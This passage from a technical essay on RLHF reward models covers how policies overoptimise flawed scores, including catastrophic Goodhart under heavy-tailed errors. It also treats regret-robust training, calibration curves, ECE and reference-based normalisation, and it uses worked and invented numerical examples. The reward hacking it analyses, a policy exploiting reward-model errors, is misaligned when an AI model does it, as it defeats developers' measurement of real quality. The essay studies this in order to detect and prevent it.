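Ranking errors have no such floor. Gans gives an example with three responses, labelled here as good, middling and overrated, whose chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the overrated one 2% of the time. The score is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which the preference data rewarded but which has no value in use. This feature is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for the three responses, so their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The overrated response is the least likely to be acceptable but has the highest score, 0.02 above the good one.

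Gans shows that acceptability must fall from 0.743 to 0.4 as the penalty vanishes. The table gives the best policy at intermediate penalty strengths. The last column shows how often the score correctly ranks two different responses drawn from that policy.

| β | Good | Middling | Overrated | Average score | Average acceptability | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 92% |
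| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 80% |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 | 0% |

The average score rises all the way down the table. Acceptability rises at first, because the policy drops the middling response, and peaks at a β of about 0.035. When β is below about 0.008, acceptability is lower than before training. These values of β look extreme only because the scores span 0.16 points. If every score were ten times larger, acceptability would start to fall at a β of about 0.35.

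A check before training would have found little wrong, because on the reference policy's responses the score has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability and ranks 92% of pairs correctly. The trouble comes from two large effects that nearly cancel. At a β of 0.01, the spurious feature multiplies the odds of the overrated response relative to the good one by $e^{32}$, and the difference in acceptability divides them by $e^{30}$. Together they multiply the odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, raising them from 1:24.5 to about 1:3.3.

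Optimisation makes a rare response more likely than a common one when the rare response's score is higher by more than β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. With the β of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, a response a million times rarer needs to score only 0.69 points higher. That is about half the standard deviation of the scores from their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model.

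Selecting among an unchanged policy's responses doesn't avoid the problem. Gans favours such selection when objectives may change after training, because it keeps a wider range of responses available. But with the same faulty score, the highest-scoring of 16 reference responses is the overrated one 28% of the time.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A developer might measure the average size of the score's errors instead of the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality that shows why this can mislead too. Let $h(y)$ be the absolute difference between a response's score and its true reward. For any $\lambda > 0$,

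$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[h(y)] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\lambda h(y)}\Big].$$

The left side is the average error on the trained policy's responses. The right side grows with how far the policy has moved, and it includes the average of an exponential of the error. Rare, large errors can dominate that exponential average even when they barely affect the ordinary average.

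Suppose a reward model is exact except on one response, which it overrates by 5 points and which the reference policy produces once in a million draws. The average error on reference responses is 0.000005 points. A policy 10 nats from the reference can produce that response 76% of the time, which raises its average error to 3.8 points, the most that the inequality allows at this distance. At 13.8 nats, a policy can produce it every time. If the reward model also scores this response slightly above the truly best one, full optimisation loses almost 5 points of true value. This loss relative to the best available policy is called regret, and here it is about a million times the average error measured on reference responses.

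A low enough error rules this out. If the average error on reference responses is ε, a response that the reference policy produces with probability $p$ can't be overrated by more than ε/$p$. This guarantee is useful only when ε is small compared with the probability of the rarest response that the policy might adopt. But language models assign some texts extremely small probabilities. In a search for high-scoring text, Kwa and colleagues found a sequence with a probability of about $10^{-582}$.

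A strong KL penalty gives a more useful guarantee. If the scores for a prompt span $R$ points, the best policy can't make any response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so the average error can't grow by more than that factor. For scores that span 1 point, the factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 485 million when β is 0.05.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues study errors of unbounded size. They write the score as true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

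The construction shifts a little probability onto extreme scores. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed, and the policy must raise its average score by at least 10 points. It can do this by making scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. It can also make scores above a million occur 0.001% of the time, which requires only about 0.00015 nats. The required divergence keeps shrinking as the policy targets more extreme scores. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, both shifts would require about 10 nats.

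If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can achieve almost no more true utility than the reference policy. The average score can therefore grow without limit while true utility barely improves. The paper calls this result catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof for language models assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, as it does for an ordinary reward model, but not that errors are independent of utility.

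The paper's favourable result assumes that error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and that utility has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, weakening the penalty can make the optimal policy's true utility arbitrarily large. Gans's example shows why light tails alone are not enough. All its scores lie between 0.48 and 0.64, so no tail is heavy, but independence fails because the spurious feature is largest where acceptability is lowest. Kwa and colleagues think that independence also fails in practice.

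The same failure can also occur without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses that score above a threshold and raising the threshold indefinitely. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the remaining responses returns to its starting value, because extreme errors then cause almost all extreme scores.

These theorems show that bad policies with high scores exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the KL distance are more likely to grow together, in which case utility may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the distance at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme those exploits are. When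 the distance is fixed, a policy can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the average score is large, lowering quality reduces the score less than exploiting less often does.

Clipping each response's score prevents the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors, but limiting only the average score doesn't help. Once the average is near its ceiling, moving the policy back towards the reference policy improves the training objective more than raising the average further, and rare responses with extreme scores can keep the average high as the policy moves back.

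### Training as if the score might be wrong

Developers can use robust optimisation to choose a policy that does tolerably well whatever errors remain undetected in the scores. In the standard version, an imagined adversary may change the scores for a prompt by a total of δ points, and the developer picks the policy with the highest value after the worst such change. Wang and colleagues propose distributionally robust regret optimisation, which instead minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same changed scores.

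In this version, the adversary does best by spending its whole budget on one high-scoring response that the policy seldom produces. The best defence sets a threshold and gives each lower-ranked response above the threshold a probability equal to the difference between its score and the threshold, divided by δ. The top-scored response gets the remaining probability. As the budget grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability, until the policy approaches a uniform distribution.

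The regret method works well against spacing errors. With scores of 0, 1 and 8 and a budget of 8 points, the standard method splits its output evenly between the two best responses, for a true value of 1.5. The regret method puts 94% of its output on the best response and 6% on the next, for a true value of 1.94. Wang and colleagues prove that their method never does worse than the standard one when true values rise with the scores.

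The formula can't correct a wrong ranking, since the leftover probability always goes to whichever response scores highest. In Gans's example, it gives the overrated response the largest share at every budget, and acceptability never exceeds 0.63, compared with 0.4 under unrestrained optimisation and 0.743 under the reference policy. It does worse than the reference policy because it doesn't account for how rarely that policy produced the overrated response. The practical algorithm may do better than the formula. It starts from the reference policy, adds a bonus to the scores inside GRPO, and enlarges the budget as the policy moves away from the reference.

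Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a policy with half a billion parameters, using a second reward model as the judge. At the best point of training, the judge's average score had risen by 1.43 points, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the standard robust method. A simpler variant, which gives the whole bonus to a single sampled response, gained 1.17. By the algorithm's best point, its training score had risen by 2.53 points, but the difference between the two gains doesn't measure how far the policy exploited errors in its reward model, because the two models' scores haven't been put on a common scale.

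The extra computation is small. Choosing the budget is harder. It is set in points of score, so it depends on the scale's unit. Wang and colleagues suggest basing a first guess on how far the training scores differ from a stronger reward model's on a pilot set, and they also use the stronger model to tune the remaining settings. A developer who had such a model might simply train on it. The stronger model also judged the results, without human evaluation. None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method beats a KL penalty with a well-chosen β. The gains also depended on how wrong the training scores were. In the main experiment, the two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. With a training model that agreed with the stronger one on 95.2%, the methods finished much closer together.

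### How far a check on reference responses reaches

Optimisation moves the policy away from the kind of text found in held-out comparisons and reference responses. Checking 1,000 reference responses and finding none seriously overrated gives 95% confidence only that less than about 0.3% of the reference policy's responses are seriously overrated. A policy needs to move just 5.8 nats of KL divergence to turn a response with a 0.3% chance into its only output. The methods that Wang and colleagues compared had moved the policy between 27 and 45 nats when they performed best. After a move of 27 nats, a policy could always give a response that the reference policy would produce about once in 500 billion draws.

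Distance alone doesn't show that this has happened. Responses in those runs could be up to 128 tokens long, so a small change of about 0.2 nats per token would add up to the same total.

People can find more errors in the same sample by reading the highest-scoring responses instead of random ones. In 500 draws from Gans's reference policy, about 10 would be the overrated response, and those would have the highest scores. They would have little effect on accuracy over random pairs, which also counts hundreds of easy comparisons. People still can't find an error this way if it never appears in the sample.

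Repeating the check on the trained policy's own responses covers the new region, but accuracy can fall there even when training has helped so far. In the table, the score ranks only 20% of pairs correctly at the point where acceptability is highest. By then the policy has almost stopped producing middling responses, so few of the pairs that the score ranks correctly remain. A fall in accuracy does suggest, though, that there is little left to gain from that score.

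Kwa and colleagues made a small start on measuring how often real reward models come near the worst case. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model also looked roughly normal, but its scores for random sequences were ambiguous.

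Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. Making the chat model produce the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. Favouring the model's own high-scoring responses raises the score far more per nat. This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in this reward model, but the search could have missed better sequences. The light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and they don't show whether the errors are largest on the worst responses.

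## Testing scores against held-out human judgments

Training turns a score gap into odds, so an exaggerated gap moves the policy further than people's preferences warrant. The most direct check is to compare the gaps with people's choices on pairs the reward model did not train on. Developers usually have these choices on hand because they set aside part of their preference data.

### From held-out pairs to a calibration curve

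The first step is to score both responses in every held-out pair and subtract the lower score from the higher. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's would make the difference positive for every correct prediction and negative for every mistake, so accuracy at any nonzero difference would automatically be 100% or 0%.

The next step is to sort the pairs into bins by score difference and count how often the labeller chose the higher-scoring response in each bin. A plot of this observed agreement against the average difference can then be compared with the logistic curve, which shows the agreement that the Bradley–Terry formula implies. Points below the curve mean that the score differences are too large to match people's preferences, and points above it mean that they are too small.

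One vote per pair is enough for this plot, because 300 votes on 300 pairs with similar gaps give a fair estimate of the average rate. They don't show how opinion divides on any single pair. The table gives an example with 1,000 pairs, and all its numbers are invented.

| Score difference | Pairs | Average difference | Implied agreement | Observed agreement | Implied after halving the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
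| 0 to 0.5 | 300 | 0.25 | 56.2% | 54% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 300 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 61% | 62.2% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 220 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 74% | 73.1% |
| 2.5 to 4 | 130 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 82% | 81.8% |
| Above 4 | 50 | 5.0 | 99.3% | 90% | 92.4% |

Weighting each bin's gap by its number of pairs gives an ECE of 9.6 percentage points, and the scores are overconfident in every bin.

Developers usually correct miscalibration by dividing every score difference $\Delta$ by one number, the temperature $T$, so that the implied agreement becomes $\sigma(\Delta/T)$. They pick the $T$ that minimises the loss used to train the reward model, computed on a separate split of the data, because fitting and measuring on the same pairs would make the result look too good. If that split gives a temperature of 2, the ECE in the table falls to 1.0 points.

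Dividing the scores by a temperature doesn't change their ranking, so the reward model still matches the labellers' choices on 66% of pairs. But the division does affect training, because a developer who trains on the raw scores with a β of 0.05 is in effect training on the calibrated scores with a β of 0.025.

The temperature can correct the unit but can't reveal an offset, because an offset cancels in every score difference and so changes neither the table nor the fitted temperature. Finding the zero point requires other evidence, such as absolute ratings or, as in quantile calibration, the scores of reference responses.

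Like a single β, a single temperature can't correct a unit that varies between kinds of text, and the variation may not show in the plot. If a one-point gap corresponds to 73% agreement on code but only 58% on chat, the pooled figure for equal numbers of both is 66%. A temperature of about 1.5 then removes the error at that gap from the plot, although the predicted agreement is now too low for code and still too high for chat. Fitting a separate temperature for each category reveals the difference, if each category has enough pairs.

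The smallest meaningful ECE also depends on the number of pairs, because observed rates vary by chance. With ten bins of 100 pairs each, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would have an ECE of about 3 percentage points.

### Published measurements

The plot comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, and Huang and colleagues repeated it in their reproduction of Reddit summarisation. They considered it a good sign that agreement with the labellers rose with the score difference, but judged their reward models "under-calibrated". They suspect the cause is the variety in the validation data. Unfamiliar pairs would indeed tend to push the points below the curve, because the reward model ranks them less accurately and nothing in its training makes their score differences correspondingly smaller.

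Their results also varied widely between annotation batches. The 1-billion-parameter model agreed with the labellers on 50.8% of pairs in one batch, no better than chance, and on 77.1% in another. Its score gaps in the first batch carried almost no information, and no finite temperature can change that. A curve that pools the two batches therefore describes neither. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reached 65.3% and 74.5% on the same batches, so the labels don't fully explain the variation.

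Labellers had also recorded a confidence rating for each validation pair. The largest model agreed with them on 76.5% of pairs rated 9 and 79.5% of pairs rated 1, and Huang and colleagues find the higher agreement at the bottom of the scale puzzling. Agreement was lowest at ratings 4 and 6, at about 58%, and the results contain no rating of 5. This pattern would make sense if the scale ran from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was. Agreement would then have risen with the strength of people's preferences, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

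*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE figure for a reward model trained without any comparisons. The training data came from real conversations with chatbots. A language model classified the user's next message after each response by how satisfied the user seemed, which gave about 186,000 responses labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model estimates the chances that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these chances. For instance, chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

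A difference $\Delta$ between two such scores has no built-in link to a preference probability. Peng and colleagues therefore took pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark whose better and worse answers often differ subtly, and used half of them to fit $a$ and $b$ in $\sigma(a\Delta+b)$. On the other half, the ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older open reward model. The fit was necessary because the plain Bradley–Terry formula greatly understated agreement. It implies 55% agreement at a gap of 0.2, but half of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, and the scores ranked 87% of those correctly.

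The second number, $b$, should be zero, because two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. A nonzero value only compensates for a curve of the wrong shape. A developer can carry $a$ into training by rescaling the scores, but can't do the same with $b$. Fitting $b$ also makes a low ECE easier to reach. For example, setting $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1.27 gives every pair a confidence of 78%, so a reward model that is right 78% of the time would have an ECE near zero even if its score gaps meant nothing. The gaps in Peng and colleagues' model are informative, since agreement rises with them, but the 2.76% applies to the fitted curve rather than to the scores a policy would train on.

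*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a larger reduction in ECE, from 26.72% to 5.18%. Its reward model is a language model that reads a response and assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9. Training on comparisons raises the probability that the preferred response has the higher rating. A further method uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to shift probability toward ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. To compute ECE on RewardBench, the researchers grouped the ratings into these three tiers and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

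The 26.72% ECE is from a row labelled only Qwen-2.5-32B, apparently the base language model before any reward training. Training on comparisons lowered the ECE to 10.62%, and the tier labels lowered it to 5.18%. The test included no Bradley–Terry model, so the drop doesn't show that ordinal ratings are better calibrated than ordinary scores.

Much of the fall in ECE also reflects higher accuracy, which rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9%. A model that was always certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate, or 30.4%, 19.0% and 9.1%. If the reported ECE measures confidence in the predicted label, as is usual, it was 88% of the error rate at first, 56% after training on comparisons and 57% with the tier labels. By this measure, the last step made the model more accurate but barely changed its overconfidence relative to its error rate.

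The 2.76% and 5.18% figures are not directly comparable. The first concerns which of two responses is better, while the second concerns the quality tier of a single response. They come from different benchmarks with different labels, and Peng and colleagues fitted two parameters on half of their test benchmark before measuring. Neither benchmark records how a group of people split over each pair. If judgments made with 80% confidence match the designated answer 80% of the time, that confidence is a sound estimate of correctness on that benchmark, but it doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of people would prefer the response.

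### Ratings and shares of votes

Absolute ratings address the offset directly. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated individual responses on qualities such as helpfulness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons between the same responses. It compared a reward model trained to predict ratings with a Bradley–Terry model on matched data, then combined the two approaches.

When a model is trained on ratings, its loss grows with the distance between its score and the rating, so adding 50 points to the score of every response to a prompt would greatly increase the loss. Ratings therefore fix both the zero and the unit of the scale. But the unit is one rating point, which may not correspond to a 73–27 split of opinion, so converting between the two still requires held-out comparisons. Raters also apply the scale differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4.

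A developer can compare scores across prompts if each response has an absolute label. Peng and colleagues took 948 responses that users had received well or badly and measured the chance that a well-received response outscores a badly received one, regardless of prompt. This measure, the ROC-AUC, is sensitive to score offsets between prompts. For example, suppose the good and bad answers to a tax question score 1 and −1, while the good and bad responses to a poem request score −4 and −6. Both prompts have the right order and the same gap, but the good poem scores below the bad tax answer, so only three of the four good–bad comparisons are correct.

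Their model did much better on this test than reward models trained on comparisons. However, it had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels came from the same kind of user feedback, sorted by the same language model. It may also have learned which prompts tend to leave users satisfied, and could then score well without judging the responses any better. That knowledge would help set a single threshold for all prompts, but it would not help reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt, because it adds the same offset to each response's score.

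Labels drawn from user reactions can also be systematically wrong. Users often react badly when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such cases, 0.3% of the dataset. Without this correction, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by only one point, so an average over all subjects would have hidden most of the drop.

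Another option is to train a judge to predict how people's votes will split. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to read two responses and state the probability that the second is better. If the stated probability is $p$ and a single vote is $y$ (1 for the second response, 0 for the first), the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$. The average reward is highest when $p$ equals the share of people who prefer the second response, even though each vote is only 0 or 1. When 73% of people prefer the second response, stating 0.73 gives an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for stating 0.5 and 0.73 for stating 1.

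One experiment compared two ways of training a judge with about the same number of votes. The first used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the second used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The second worked better, probably because it covered ten times as many prompts. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, agreement with the majority vote was 80.7% without training, 83.1% with the first approach and 87.1% with the second.

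The gain in calibration was less consistent. Dividing the untrained Gemma judge's outputs by a temperature, a single fitted parameter, cut its ECE from 12.9% to 8.3%, slightly better than the 8.8% from reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the temperature cut ECE from 21.0% to 15.3%, while reinforcement learning reached a much lower 10.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial language model, cast these votes while playing randomly chosen personas, so they aren't human judgments. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three people. The Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time and GPT-4 66.5%. They report agreement on this set but not calibration, so it is unknown whether the predicted probabilities match how people's labels split.

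A judge that reads both responses together can also give inconsistent probabilities when their order is swapped. If it gives the first response a 0.7 probability of being better, swapping the two should change that probability to 0.3. Scoring each response separately guarantees this. For the trained Gemma judge, which read both together, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.10 on average.

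### Errors that cancel in the average

A reliability plot can look perfect while the scores are badly biased. Suppose people agree with the scores on 91% of pairs when the higher-scoring response is plain, and on 55% when it is full of bold text and emojis. With equal numbers of both, a bin with an implied agreement of 73% also has an observed agreement of 73%. The ECE is zero, but reinforcement learning would still train the policy to overuse emojis. Finding such a bias requires splitting the pairs by the suspected trait before drawing the plot.

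*CHARM* groups reward scores by the language model that wrote each response. Chatbot Arena gives each language model an Elo rating, as in chess, and the difference between two ratings implies a win rate. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. To calculate a second win rate from the reward scores, the researchers have both models answer the same prompts, apply the logistic function to each score difference, and average the results. If the reward scores reflect people's preferences, the two win rates should roughly match.

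They summarise the mismatch by dividing the distance between the two win rates by the larger of the expected win rate and its complement. An expected win rate of 45% and an implied one of 80% would give $0.35/0.55$, or 0.64. Five open reward models had mismatches between 0.16 and 0.64 when comparing GPT-4o-mini with a preference-trained version of Google's Gemma 2. All five correlated strongly with the Elo ratings across many language models, so the overall correlation did little to reveal these mismatches.

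To correct the bias, the researchers add a constant to all the overrated model's scores, chosen so that the implied win rate matches the expected one. If the score gap were the same on every prompt, lowering the implied win rate from 80% to 45% would take a constant of −1.6 points. Unlike an offset shared by all responses to a prompt, this constant applies to only one response in each pair, so it can change which response wins. The researchers relabel 20,000 pairs using the shifted scores, then train the reward model further on the new labels.

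For the reward model with the largest mismatch, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, and accuracy on its chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same pairs with unshifted labels left average RM-Bench accuracy at 70.0%, so the gain came from the shift. The reward model with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse. Across the model pairs tested, the mismatch correlated with the later improvement (correlation 0.75), so it is a useful check even for developers who never apply the correction.

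A single constant doesn't fit every type of prompt equally well. The mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, and using a separate shift for each type raised the RM-Bench score by 0.9 points. The correction may also overshoot on particular traits. Before it, responses with emojis appeared among the winners 2.4 times as often as among the losers. Afterwards the ratio was 0.6, so the labels were now biased against emojis rather than neutral.

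Different kinds of error can also produce the same average win rate. If the scores favour the right responses but every gap is twice as large as it should be, the stronger model's implied win rate will usually be too high. *CHARM* would then lower that model's scores, although only the scale needed changing. Fitting a temperature on ordinary pairs first would reduce this problem. The method also assumes that ratings from the Arena's prompts apply to the developer's own.

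Length is a simpler trait to check because a program can count it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* fits a smooth curve to scores as a function of response length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor and needs no retraining.

The simpler alternative is a flat length penalty, which the paper set at one point per thousand characters. Its effect depends on the scale of the scores, so the same penalty helped most of the reward models tested as judges but had no effect on one. Fitting the curve to each reward model's own scores avoids this problem. Across 33 reward models, the fitted curve cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. According to the paper, the 3.11-point average gain on RewardBench came from applying the flat penalty first and then the curve.

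The correction also raised the correlation between one reward model's ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena's from 0.906 to 0.951. When the team used the same reward model's corrected scores to choose training pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the trained model's answers were 22% shorter than with uncorrected scores, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 42% to 51%.

This method uses no human judgments, so it provides no check on its assumption that length is unrelated to quality. In the Reddit data, the median chosen summary was 32 tokens long and the median rejected one was 30, which hints that people may slightly prefer longer summaries. The method has a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, and held-out pairs can help a developer choose how much to subtract. The developer can also draw one reliability plot for pairs where the longer response scores higher and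 another for pairs where the shorter one does. If length bias is the problem, observed agreement will fall further below predicted agreement in the first plot. Pairs can be split the same way for other traits, such as the confident wording that some reward models favour.

### Disagreement, large gaps and unfamiliar text

With only one vote per pair, we can't tell whether people disagree or the reward model is wrong. Suppose a bin has 70% implied and 70% observed agreement, so it adds nothing to the ECE. On every pair, 70% of people might prefer the higher-scoring response, in which case the scores are exactly right. But it might also be that everyone prefers the higher-scoring response on 70% of the pairs and nobody does on the other 30%. The reward model then ranks 30% of the pairs wrongly, and a policy can exploit those mistakes.

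Even a few hundred pairs with several human votes each would let a developer distinguish the two cases, which thousands of single votes can't do. With ten votes per pair, the average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares would be about 0.02 in the first case, from chance variation alone, and 0.21 in the second. Li and colleagues report this measure as well as ECE, and their best Gemma judge scored 0.076 against the simulated votes.

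Language models are a risky substitute for human votes. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model agreed with human labellers on 63% of validation pairs, but with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time. A developer relying on GPT-3.5 would have concluded that this reward model was worse than chance.

The curve is also least certain at large score differences, which matter most when training a policy. In the invented table, only 50 pairs have a difference above 4, and labellers agreed with the scores on 45 of them. The true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, which corresponds to a calibrated gap of 1.3 to 3.1 points. At a β of 0.1, the trained policy's odds of giving the better response would be about 65 million times higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. Adding deliberately poor responses would produce more pairs with large differences, but these would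 mostly test contrasts that any reward model gets right.

Finally, the test pairs come from older policies. A random split makes this problem worse, because the same language models then wrote both the training and the test responses. Holding out every response from some of the models is a harder and more relevant test, and repeating the check on new pairs from the policy during training is better still.

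*CHARM* provides some evidence that a curve drawn on older text won't hold for text the policy writes after reinforcement learning. The language models that its reward models overrated had all undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the responses that people or reward models favour. Reinforcement learning against a reward model pushes a policy in the same direction.

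## Scoring reference responses to set a zero and a unit

Held-out comparisons can show that a reward model's score gaps are twice too large, but they can't show where zero should be. The usual remedy is to score some responses of known origin and shift the scale so that their average score is zero. This needs no new human judgments. The meaning of that zero depends on which responses the developer picks and whether they apply the same shift to every prompt.

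### Choosing what zero means

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took both the zero and the unit from the pretrained model's own samples. They rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the task's prompts and that model's responses to them. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the original OpenAI code in 2023, spell out the arithmetic. The code measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the raw scores on these samples, and replaces each score $r$ by

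$$g\,r+b,\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sigma},\qquad b=-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the raw scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the gain $g$ is 0.4 and the bias $b$ is −1.6, so a raw score of 6.5 becomes 1. The code calculates $g$ and $b$ once before training the reward model and again afterwards.

Ziegler and colleagues set the zero and unit this way to keep the scale consistent. In their online runs, they kept collecting comparisons during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting with a new random output layer. Each retraining could have changed the level and spread of the scores, making the same β a stronger or weaker penalty than before.

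Normalisation also made their fixed penalty easier to interpret. They wanted each continuation to have a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, and gave a reward of −1 to any that didn't. On the normalised scale, −1 is one standard deviation below the average score of the pretrained model's samples, which is worse than about 84% of them if the scores follow a bell curve.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead shifted the scores so that the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, did the same with example answers written by its labelers. Its stated reason is that the loss doesn't change when all rewards shift by the same amount.

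Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the unit, so a one-point gap still implies the same strength of preference. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the unit. In the example above, one normalised point equals 2.5 raw points, so a one-point gap now implies a 92% preference instead of 73%. Applying the logistic function to normalised scores without first undoing this division will give the wrong probabilities, even if the reward model is well calibrated.

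The three zeros are quite different standards: the average sample from a pretrained model, the average summary by a Reddit user, and the average answer by a hired labeler. Human references aren't always a high standard either. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7, and 23% of the Reddit references got a 7, compared with 45% of the summaries from their largest model trained with reinforcement learning. On news articles, the labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. If a reward model shared that preference and its zero came from those references, copying the first three sentences would tend to score above zero.

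The sign of a policy's average score also doesn't show whether people would prefer its responses to the reference responses more often than not. Suppose a policy beats the reference by 0.5 points on nine prompts out of ten and loses by 6 points on the tenth, where it writes gibberish. Its average score is −0.15, but the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people would prefer its responses 56% of the time.

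### One constant for many prompts

The earlier teams used a single constant for the whole dataset, which leaves every prompt's offset in place. Rafailov and colleagues describe this kind of normalisation as setting the expected reward to zero "for all x", where x is the prompt. That wording suggests a separate zero for each prompt, but the expectation in their formula runs over prompts as well as responses.

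If the reference answer to a tax question scores 4 and the reference poem for another prompt scores −6, adding 1 to every score makes the two references average zero, but their individual scores are then 5 and −5. A rule that keeps responses with positive scores could still keep a poor tax answer and drop a good poem.

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt avoids this:

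$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference's score from a response's score cancels the prompt's offset, so zero means the response scored the same as that reference. Muhtar and colleagues used this difference to control their satellite-image reward. However, the developer needs a reference for every training prompt, and a poor reference makes all the responses to its prompt look good. Averaging the scores of several references reduces that risk.

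A less obvious flaw of a global standard deviation is that the prompts' arbitrary offsets affect the unit. Suppose scores vary within each prompt with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 2. The overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.24$, and dividing by it shrinks a one-point gap to 0.45. A second reward model with the same gaps within prompts but no variation between them would keep the gap at 1. The two models imply the same preference on every pair, but after normalisation the same β gives a penalty 2.24 times as strong with the first model.

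A reward model's scores can also have a normal overall mean and standard deviation but barely differ on some prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) put several reward models on one scale, using the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores for 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. One model was the ground-truth reward with the scores for half the training prompts multiplied by 0.001, which leaves each prompt's outputs in the correct order. If the scores originally had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each prompt, the shrunken version after normalising has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 overall, but a standard deviation of 1.41 on half the prompts and 0.0014 on the other half.

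Using more prompts also gives a more precise estimate of a global mean than using more outputs per prompt, because outputs for the same prompt share its offset. With the standard deviations of 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the standard error is 0.09 with ten outputs for each of 500 prompts and 0.03 with one output for each of 5,000 prompts.

### Frozen and moving statistics

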